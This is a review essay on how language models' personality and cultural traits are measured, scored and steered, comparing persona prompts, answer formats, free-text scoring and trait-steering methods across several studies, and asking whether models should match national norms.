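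The ratings and the choices measure different things, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of format. Nobody coded which of the three actions the written replies recommended, and one of the paper's examples suggests that the recommended action would not always match the chosen one. A user complains that her boyfriend answers all feedback with "I didn't mean to". In Korean, GPT-5.5 suggests telling him gently that the impact matters more than the intention, while with the Korean-speaker persona it suggests demanding that he take responsibility. GPT-5.5 chose redirection in the first case and confrontation in the second, but both replies tell the user to raise the issue with him directly, which the study defines as confrontation.

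The loss of practical guidance probably has little to do with any particular culture, since it was about the same for East Asian (−0.98), Middle Eastern (−0.93), Germanic (−0.93) and Romance (−1.08) personas. A simpler explanation is that a model gives shorter, more casual advice when told to be a person than when acting as an assistant. Giving the models a native English speaker persona would test this, but Won and Hu did not include one.

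The choices do seem to vary with the language. The persona chose confrontation 28.0% of the time for East Asian languages and 37.0% for Germanic ones. In the native-language version, the figures were 23.0% and 34.1%, and the four language groups ranked in the same order. Translation explains part of the native-language gap, since translating the questions into the languages and back produced a gap of about 4 points by itself. It can't explain the persona's gap, because the persona version used the original questions.

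Translation also cannot explain why the persona gave less practical guidance. When the model read the question in the other language but replied directly in English, it still gave much more guidance than the persona did. Length is harder to rule out, because the native-language replies in the paper's two additional examples are longer, which leaves more room for concrete steps.

Won and Hu also repeated the judging with a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, and found the same direction for all five average style effects and for seven of the eight kinds of guidance. The main pattern also held when they reworded the persona or kept only the best-translated questions.

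The averages hide large differences between models. Six of the eight gave clearly less guidance as a persona than in the native-language version. GPT-5.5 gave almost the same amount in both, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave slightly more as a persona. These two models also had the largest differences in the forced choice. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation 30.4% of the time as a persona and 19.3% in the native-language version. Two of the Google models chose it slightly less often as a persona.

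The study has no human comparison, so we can't tell whether the persona or the native-language version is closer to how Koreans give advice. Its personas are also assigned a native language rather than a nationality. For personality tests, the safest inference is that an English prompt with a persona can't replace a test in the local language unless someone has compared the two. CulturalPersonas uses English persona prompts throughout.

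### Comparing, rating and staying neutral

Some format effects appear even when the language stays the same and the model isn't asked to imitate a nationality. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used a hiring task to measure the cultural values of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into 100 contrasting pairs, such as an individualist and a collectivist version of the same letter.

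In the comparative format, the models rated how strongly they preferred one letter to the other. In the absolute format, they rated each letter separately and the researchers took the difference. The two formats gave significantly different results for three of the six dimensions, with effects of 0.08 to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. The comparative format produced more extreme preferences. One likely reason is that a model can give two good letters the same rating and still prefer one when comparing them directly.

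Changing the rating scale between four, five and six points had significant but small effects, of at most 0.09. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before giving a rating had an effect of up to 0.77. The paper uses different formulas for two-way and three-way comparisons, so these effect sizes are only roughly comparable. Still, scale length seems to matter much less than whether the model has to reason first.

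In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the value of human lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some nationalities over others. On a five-point scale, it chose the neutral option every time. The four-point scale may have made almost random choices look like a preference for some nationalities. But the neutral option is also the answer that looks best, so GPT-4o could have chosen it despite having a weak preference.

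These findings are about values and hiring, but personality tests that use matched pairs differ from those that use Likert ratings in much the same way. A difference between two countries on one kind of test may therefore shrink or disappear on the other.

### Taking away the options

Researchers disagree about whether fixed options make models look more or less aligned with a culture. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which also tests cultural values, summarises the dispute. It reports that Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural alignment effects when models no longer had to choose from a fixed set of options. It also reports that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers moved towards random choice after correction for the order and labels of the options.

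The two results may be compatible, because the researchers changed different things. Kabir and colleagues let models answer without fixed options, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the options and corrected for biases such as picking whichever one is labelled A. Suppose a survey always lists the typical American answer first. A model that tends to pick option A will look American until someone shuffles the options, and then its answers will look random. The same model might still write recognisably Japanese replies in free text.

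Stronger alignment in free text could also come partly from the scoring, if a judge counts surface details such as a bow as alignment.

Other work in the same review gives mixed evidence on whether the answer format matters. Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. In a spot check for another values test, CDEval, five out of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side, but a forced choice would have recorded each of them as favouring one. In a third test, STONIC, the median correlation between a model's ranking of values on a questionnaire and in its written completions was only 0.04.

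GYROval avoids the problem by using one format throughout. Twenty models chose between two reasonable courses of action in each scenario, and 11 of them also answered a Russian translation. Didenko and colleagues report that the models' ranking stayed much the same across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even where scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A test like this can be useful for ranking models on values, but it is less useful for comparing a model with a human norm, because that comparison depends on the actual scores.

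Model rankings on personality may be less stable. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Trhlik and colleagues, who used a classifier to read emotions and Big Five traits from the free text of nine models in five settings. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.66, where 1 means the same order in every setting. For individual traits and emotions it ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, so some rankings changed considerably with the setting.

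### A national difference in eight designs

The clearest case of a national difference that persists when the format changes comes from JEV, a model released in September 2026. JEV takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each one, never text. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) gave it a 24-item survey of Hofstede's cultural values in English and Arabic. JEV answered as 12 Saudi personas, as 12 American personas matched to them in age and gender, and with no persona.

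The researchers sent 1,200 prompts in eight versions, 30 times each, and collected 288,000 answers. The repeats were almost identical, so they added little evidence. The versions varied how the prompt described the persona, whether the answers were separate options or steps on a scale, and which end of the scale came first. One version asked how the person described would answer, and another sent all 24 questions together.

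In all eight designs, the Saudi–American difference across the six dimensions pointed in the same overall direction as the difference between the two countries' published scores. In the main design in English, JEV covered 87% of the published difference but was 62% of its size away from it. This is like aiming for a point 100 metres to the north and ending up 87 metres north and 61 metres to one side. Much of the error came from long-term orientation, on which JEV's Saudi personas scored 33 points below its American ones, while the published Saudi score is 10 points above the American score. A result can therefore be stable across formats and still be wrong on one dimension. The published scores are also only a rough guide, because they come from different periods and samples.

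In Arabic, JEV showed only 62% of the published difference. To find out why, Asseri and Asseri combined English instructions with Arabic questions and the reverse. The smaller difference was mainly due to the language of the questions, not the language of the persona description. For example, JEV's Saudi personas agreed more strongly than its American ones that nobody should break an organisation's rules, but only when the question was in English. In the GPT-4 study, by contrast, switching to Korean lowered conscientiousness equally for both nationalities, so the gap between them stayed the same.

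Asking JEV questions in Arabic did not have the same effect as giving it a Saudi persona. On a scale from 0 (its answers with American personas) to 1 (its answers with Saudi personas), its answers without a persona scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. They were closer to the American personas' answers in 15 of the 16 combinations of design and language.

JEV's results are about values, and all eight designs used the same five answer options. The results show that a national difference can remain after many changes to a fixed-answer test. Because the model can't write, they don't show whether the difference would also appear in free text.

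## Why are subtle traits harder to score and to match to human norms in free text?

Some traits are harder to see in a model's free text than others. Dey and colleagues found that the gains from CulturalPersonas in free text were about twice as large for openness and conscientiousness as for extraversion and agreeableness. For Saudi Arabia, switching from TRAIT to CulturalPersonas brought the models 13.8% closer to the human norm on openness but only 2.0% closer on agreeableness.

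The table shows the percentage by which CulturalPersonas reduced the Wasserstein distance. The free-text columns are averages over the six countries. The last column gives the smallest and largest reductions in the 30 fixed-answer comparisons (six countries times five other tests).

| Trait | Free text, against TRAIT | Free text, against Big5Chat | Fixed answers, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
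| Openness | 12.5 | 12.0 | 13.4 to 35.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 12.1 | 11.7 | 12.9 to 34.4 |
| Neuroticism | 9.5 | 7.6 | 0.2 to 58.7 |
| Extraversion | 6.2 | 6.5 | 0.6 to 87.7 |
| Agreeableness | 5.9 | 5.4 | 1.5 to 73.8 |

In free text, the traits rank similarly by gain across countries, with openness and conscientiousness gaining more than extraversion and agreeableness in 47 of the 48 possible pairings. Fixed answers show no such order. Compared with TRAIT, extraversion gained more than agreeableness in Japan (87.7% versus 9.3%) but less in Brazil (13.5% versus 34.4%).

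In all 30 fixed-answer comparisons, the gains for openness and conscientiousness are between 0.4 and 1.4 points above the average of the five traits, while the gains for the other three traits vary widely. Separately measured traits would rarely line up like that, and the paper doesn't explain why they do. Someone should recompute these figures from the models' answers before anyone relies on them. The free-text figures don't have this pattern, but they depend on the similarity scoring described earlier, which pulls the scores of almost all replies towards the midpoint.

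A small gain doesn't necessarily mean a poor match, because the distance hardly changes if a model sounds equally agreeable on every test.

### What makes a trait hard to read

Subtle traits often show in the tone of a reply and in what the reply leaves out. In one Japanese scenario, a manager assigns extra last-minute work that is someone else's responsibility, and all three models accept it. Llama-3-8B doesn't complain. GPT-4o-mini later mentions, "with deference", that it may struggle if this happens often. Qwen2-7B says "No worries, I've got it" and gently suggests planning better next time.

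Dey and colleagues see Japanese-style cooperation in the replies from Llama and GPT-4o-mini, and friendly American directness in Qwen2's. But GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2 both accept the work and then raise the problem, differing only in wording. Llama's reply is cooperative mostly in that it doesn't complain.

A reply can also show several traits at once. One neuroticism question, set in South Africa, is about how an overwhelmed student copes while helping a struggling classmate. Planning and managing one's schedule is graded as medium neuroticism, and keeping a steady study routine as moderately low. A model that writes "I'd draw up a timetable" would probably get a middling neuroticism score, even though planning is a sign of conscientiousness and calm and nervous students might both do it.

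The same act can have different meanings and purposes in different settings, a point that *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) takes from the psychologists Gordon Allport and David Funder. Acts as different as reassuring a friend and accepting a compromise can also express the same trait, agreeableness.

An Indian question in CulturalPersonas asks how someone would host dinner for relatives who eat together almost every day. The answer rated most conscientious is a detailed plan for seating, diets and decor, and the one rated least conscientious is to cook and let everyone sort themselves out. That grading makes sense for a formal dinner with strangers, but in a family that eats together most evenings, a seating plan might seem strange, and leaving people to find their usual chairs might show only that they know each other well.

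Some situations have only one sensible reply. Nearly everyone would call an ambulance for a colleague who collapsed at work, so the same response from a model reveals nothing about its agreeableness. Milder cases are common in tests of assistants, such as a support agent apologising to an angry customer because the job requires it.

Training narrows the range further, because developers reward agreeable, moderate text. Zhang and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained. Before they tried to change its character, it picked the agreeable option in 71% of TRAIT's scenarios, the conscientious one in 87% and the neurotic one in 21%. Dey and colleagues found that without cultural priming their models defaulted to neutral language, which affected agreeableness and extraversion most. If almost every reply deserves a 4 out of 5 for agreeableness, a scorer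 must distinguish a 3.9 from a 4.1, and few of the methods described earlier are that precise.

These difficulties probably affect openness and conscientiousness less, because those traits more often show in a choice, such as stopping at a festival or making a plan. Similarity scoring mostly reflects what a text is about, so it should detect a choice more easily than a tone. That would account for the order in the table, but nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

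### One reply to a colleague

The Japanese feedback scenario described earlier, in which the primed model offers to discuss a colleague's project presentation in private, shows several of these problems at once. Dey and colleagues treat the reply as a Japanese form of agreeableness. It could equally reflect low extraversion, if the speaker dislikes talking in front of a group, or ordinary office manners.

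CulturalPersonas scores each reply on the trait its question tests. A reply to a question about agreeableness counts towards agreeableness, but the same words would count as reserve in reply to a question about extraversion.

More scenarios could separate the readings. If the presentation were excellent, a kind speaker would have no reason to hide praise, but one who avoids attention might still wait until after the meeting to give it. If fixing the project would take the speaker an evening, good manners would require only a polite remark, but a very agreeable colleague might offer to stay and help.

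How much the reply reveals also depends on local custom. If 60% of agreeable people and 20% of disagreeable people in an office would keep their criticism private, and both kinds of people are equally common, then someone who keeps criticism private has a 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, chance of being agreeable. In an office where the figures are 90% and 80%, the chance is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, barely better than a guess. A scorer used to the first office's customs would overrate the agreeableness of almost everyone in the second.

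### Advice in 2,262 dilemmas

One way around the problem is to use situational judgement tests, which describe situations where the trait decides between two opposite actions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) presents such tests for empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, traits from a model of emotional intelligence rather than the Big Five.

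The researchers started with 260 questionnaire statements and dropped those that can't become advice, such as "I sweat when anxious". They turned the remaining 155 into recommendations, so a statement about putting yourself in the shoes of someone who has upset you became advice to do so. A language model then wrote 16 dilemmas for each recommendation, each with one action that follows it and one that goes against it.

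Three people checked every dilemma, and 2,262 passed. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers paired 100 dilemmas with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%.

Ten other people then chose the better action in each dilemma. The 25 models were told to commit to one action and replied in their own words, 20 times per dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash matched each reply to one of the two actions, and its matches agreed with the researchers' in all 100 replies they checked. Matching a reply to an action is much easier than rating a trait, but tone doesn't affect the match, so a warm refusal and a cold one get the same score.

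When people agreed on an action, the larger models usually recommended it too, but even some of the strongest recommended the opposite in 15% to 20% of cases. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters did much worse. When only about eight of the ten people agreed, these smaller models often did little better than chance.

Some of these misses may come from the small human samples. If people were evenly divided on a dilemma, a random sample of ten would still split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. All ten would agree only 0.2% of the time, so disagreement with a unanimous group is stronger evidence of a real mismatch. For instance, all ten people advised a user to check their savings and work schedule before booking a trip to Iceland in a five-minute sale, while Grok 4 advised booking at once.

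In two of the other examples, the majority's answer would be risky to use as a standard elsewhere. Most people thought that a manager should hide their fear of layoffs from a panicking team, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting the fear to build trust. Most would also confront a colleague who was spreading lies about them, even in an office that dislikes conflict, but Gemini 3 Flash advised letting it go.

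About 93% of the human judgements came from England and the United States, and a Japanese sample might well agree with Gemini. Taubenfeld and colleagues report that raters from other countries supported each trait about as often overall as those from England and the United States. But two groups can have the same average over hundreds of dilemmas and still disagree about many of them.

Even when people split evenly, a single model gave the same recommendation in more than 91% of its 20 replies, on average. This comparison is a little unfair because it compares one adviser with ten people, and a person who answered the same question 20 times would probably be consistent too.

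In a fairer comparison, using one reply from each of ten models from different families, agreement never fell below 83%. Ten models choosing at random would average 62% agreement, since ten coin tosses seldom split exactly five to five. The models therefore share leanings that people don't. Questionnaires would not have shown this, because all 25 models described themselves as fairly unimpulsive, but most favoured the impulsive action when people were divided.

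A model can choose the popular action in most dilemmas and still produce a distribution of actions quite unlike the human one. On the dilemmas that divide people, which are the ones that reveal personality, nearly all simulated citizens in a sample would choose the same action.

### Changing a trait on a questionnaire and in conversation

Traits would be easier to see if models expressed them more strongly, and researchers have tried several ways to make them do so. Some methods work well on fixed answers but poorly in conversation, and others do the reverse.

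*FATE-5*, published in October 2026, compares several methods on three open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Each method received five target scores from 0 to 100. To test fixed answers, the researchers gave the models two questionnaires and compared the resulting scores with the targets. To test free text, they had two agents with random profiles talk for ten turns about a topic suited to one trait, such as a stressful deadline for neuroticism. Judges picked the agent that showed more of the trait and rated how natural the dialogue sounded.

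The simplest method states the target scores in the prompt. Steering adds a pattern associated with the trait to the model's internal activity while it writes. The new method trains a small network to turn the five scores into 64 vectors, which go in front of the text like an invisible prompt. The network learns from dialogues and from questionnaire answers that fit the target. The researchers then train the model to prefer replies that another model rates as natural and close to the target.

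Ranges in the table cover the three models. Always giving the midpoint would produce a questionnaire error of about 28.9 points, and guessing would identify the right agent 50% of the time. People judged only the dialogues from Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Questionnaire: correlation with target | Questionnaire: typical error | Right agent, model judges | Right agent, people | Naturalness out of 100, people |
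|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in the prompt | 0.65 to 0.94 | 18.0 to 25.4 | 51% to 65% | 73% | 74 |
| Steering | 0.15 to 0.78 | 26.8 to 28.8 | 74% to 80% | 79% | 20 |
| *FATE-5* | 0.97 to 0.99 | 8.9 to 12.4 | 73% to 76% | 79% | 68 |

The new method follows its targets almost perfectly on questionnaires, but observers picked the wrong agent in about a quarter of its dialogues. Some of these errors are unavoidable. If the targets are evenly spread, two random agents will be within 10 points of each other in 19% of dialogues, and even an excellent judge would struggle to tell them apart.

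The questionnaire result is also less surprising than it looks, because this was the only method trained on questionnaires. It was tested on two questionnaires that were not used in training, but one of the test questionnaires, the BFI-2, is an extended version of the Big Five Inventory, which was used in training.

The full method's advantage over prompting in conversation is uncertain. If the 984 human evaluations were split evenly among the study's five methods, the 6-point gap between 79% and 73% has a margin of error of about 9 points. In a separate Llama-3-8B comparison, model judges picked the right agent 69.0% of the time with a plain numerical prompt and 75.3% with the full method, but rated the plain prompt's dialogues as slightly more natural. With 100 dialogues per method, the difference in accuracy could also be due to chance.

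Without the questionnaire training, the judges' accuracy in dialogue fell from 75.3% to 51.3%, which is no better than guessing. Training questionnaire answers and conversation together can therefore link them. This is consistent with the weak links found earlier in ordinary models, which had no such training.

Li and colleagues, who built Big5Chat, object that many persona prompts borrow wording from questionnaires, so a model's answers may only echo the prompt. They wanted models to learn from how people write instead.

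They trained one generator per trait on 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with the writers' trait scores. To choose each next word of a dialogue, they multiplied the generator's scores for the candidate words by a factor that sets how strongly the trait shows, then added the results to an ordinary model's scores. The resulting dialogues cover 10,000 situations, with a high and a low version for each of the five traits.

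Models trained on these dialogues outperformed prompted ones on two fixed-answer tests, the Big Five Inventory and the IPIP-NEO. The clearest figures for open text are for the generators, not the models trained on their output. A classifier recognised the intended trait level in 80.4% of the generators' posts, compared with 59.2% of posts by GPT-4o-mini, which was only prompted.

The classifier learned from the same Facebook collection as the generators, so it may partly be detecting a shared style. It was also right on 93.8% of real posts, whereas systems that infer people's traits from their writing are usually right about 60% of the time. This may mean that the labels have an unusually close link to the wording of the posts.

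For the prompted GPT-4o-mini, the classifier did best on openness (64.0%) and worst on extraversion (56.0%) and agreeableness (57.0%), which resembles the order in the CulturalPersonas results. For the trained generators, the gap almost disappeared, with scores of 82.5%, 80.0% and 81.0% on the same three traits. The differences for GPT-4o-mini are small enough to be chance. If they are real, agreeableness is hard to detect partly because the trait is subtle and partly because prompted chat models express it faintly.

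In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They used the answers to find a direction in the model's internal activity for each Big Five trait. When they added the extraversion direction to that activity and asked the model to pick five of ten statements about itself, its choices moved in steps from introverted to extraverted as the steering grew stronger. When the prompt also described an extraverted person, steering had no visible effect.

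Frising and Balcells saw little change from steering in open text, which they read but did not score. They point out that a trait may show only faintly in a hypothetical scenario, or that a situation such as customer service may override the steering. Yet in the dialogue experiment above, steering made traits easy to recognise but did badly on questionnaires. The strength of the steering may explain much of this, because an exaggerated character is easy to identify. Frising and Balcells stopped before the text became gibberish, whereas the steered dialogues scored only 20 out of 100 for naturalness.

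Zhang and colleagues tried a finer kind of steering. They collected 500 pairs of opposite reactions per trait. Both reactions in a pair were set in the same situation, so the situation could not explain the difference between them. They then looked for a single internal feature that was active for one reaction and mostly inactive for the other. To test the features, they had the model write out its reasoning on TRAIT's scenarios before choosing an option. The score still comes from fixed options, but the model has to produce a coherent text first.

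Strengthening the neuroticism feature raised the share of neurotic choices from 21% to 44%, and weakening it lowered the share to 10%. Doing the same with the openness feature had almost no effect (54% and 52%). A persona prompt changed openness more, to 62% or 40%, but neuroticism less, to 22% or 13%. A cruder form of steering raised neuroticism to 93%, which would look like a success from the trait score alone, but only 14% of the replies were usable.

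The same features also changed performance on tests of social skill. More agreeableness improved anger management but worsened performance on several tasks that require self-direction. More extraversion improved expression but reduced attention to detail. Zhang and colleagues consider these patterns consistent with research on people. Some are, but more neuroticism also improved the capacity for social warmth, which few psychologists would have predicted. These results come from one small model tested in English.

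### Should a model match a national norm?

Researchers who can adjust a model's traits have to decide what levels to set. Dey and colleagues use the personality distribution of a country's people as the target for a model that represents that country. The best argument for this is that a model without a target isn't neutral. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed models' answers on a map of cultural values, and the answers of a model told to respond as a "typical person" fell among those of Europe's Catholic countries. Naming another country moved the answers only part of the way toward that country's position, and the answers varied much less than people's do. If someone used such a model to pilot a survey in India, the results would be skewed toward European values.

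This argument is convincing for simulations of a population, and some researchers already build national averages into their personas. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (2026) draws the traits of its American and Canadian personas from distributions based on published national means. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) shifts its personas' traits for six countries according to Hofstede's cultural dimensions.

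In the second study, differences between the simulated groups went in the same direction as published differences in up to 75% of cases. That is a modest success, since guessing would be right half the time and the personas started with shifts based on the same dimensions. The smaller of two Gemma models distinguished the countries strongly, but the larger one barely did.

The best argument against matching is that it easily produces stereotypes, which the usual measures may not detect. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, examined whether simulated countries differ from one another as much as real ones do. For each question, they averaged the countries' answer distributions and measured how far each country was from that average. They then divided the simulated distance by the human one. A result of 100% means the simulated differences are the right size,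 a lower result means the model understates them, and a higher result means it exaggerates them.

Simulated people from Argentina, Australia and India answered a Big Five questionnaire. When the prompt said only where the person was born and lived, the measure of differences between countries was 265% to 501% of the human value, depending on the model. This measure grows roughly with the square of the differences, so the gaps between countries were about 1.6 to 2.2 times the human size. With detailed personas in the style of *DeepPersona*, the measure was 31% to 59% of the human value, so the gaps were too small, at about 0.6 to 0.8 times the human size.

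The detailed personas nevertheless had the smallest Wasserstein distance from human answers in seven of the eight combinations of model and survey. Differences between countries barely affect a distance measure because they are so small compared with the models' other errors. On a related measure, giving all three countries the same personality distribution would add an error only 2.3% as large as the models' typical error. A smaller distance from the norm, such as the one reported for CulturalPersonas, is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about a country.

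Chae and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures the size of the differences but not their direction, so a simulation that swapped Argentina and India could still score 100%. They also drew the attributes of their detailed personas without regard to country, which would reduce the differences regardless of what the model had learned about each country. The exaggeration from simple country prompts is harder to attribute to the study's method, and it is consistent with *From Anger to Joy* (2025), which assigned 110 nationalities to four models and found that they overgeneralised cultural norms about emotion.

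Matching human norms is a poor guide for a model that serves individuals, even if the norms are accurate. If two countries differ by 0.3 standard deviations in agreeableness and we pair random people from each, the person from the less agreeable country will be the more agreeable one in about 42% of pairs. A user's country is therefore very weak evidence about the user. Dey and colleagues warn that their results apply to populations and should not be used to stereotype individuals.

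People also don't necessarily want an assistant that resembles them. For example, a support agent doesn't need to be as anxious as the average customer. Taubenfeld and colleagues use the human distribution to diagnose problems and don't argue that an assistant should draw its advice from it at random. They worry that one model advising millions of people may push them all in the same direction on questions they disagree on.

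Local services are the hardest case, because culture clearly matters to them. A tutoring app in Japan should probably account for the fact that many students would prefer criticism in private. But this is a convention about how to treat people, and the app can follow it without having the average Japanese score on any trait. It can also drop the convention when a student in Osaka asks for blunt comments on a presentation, because that request is better information than a national average.
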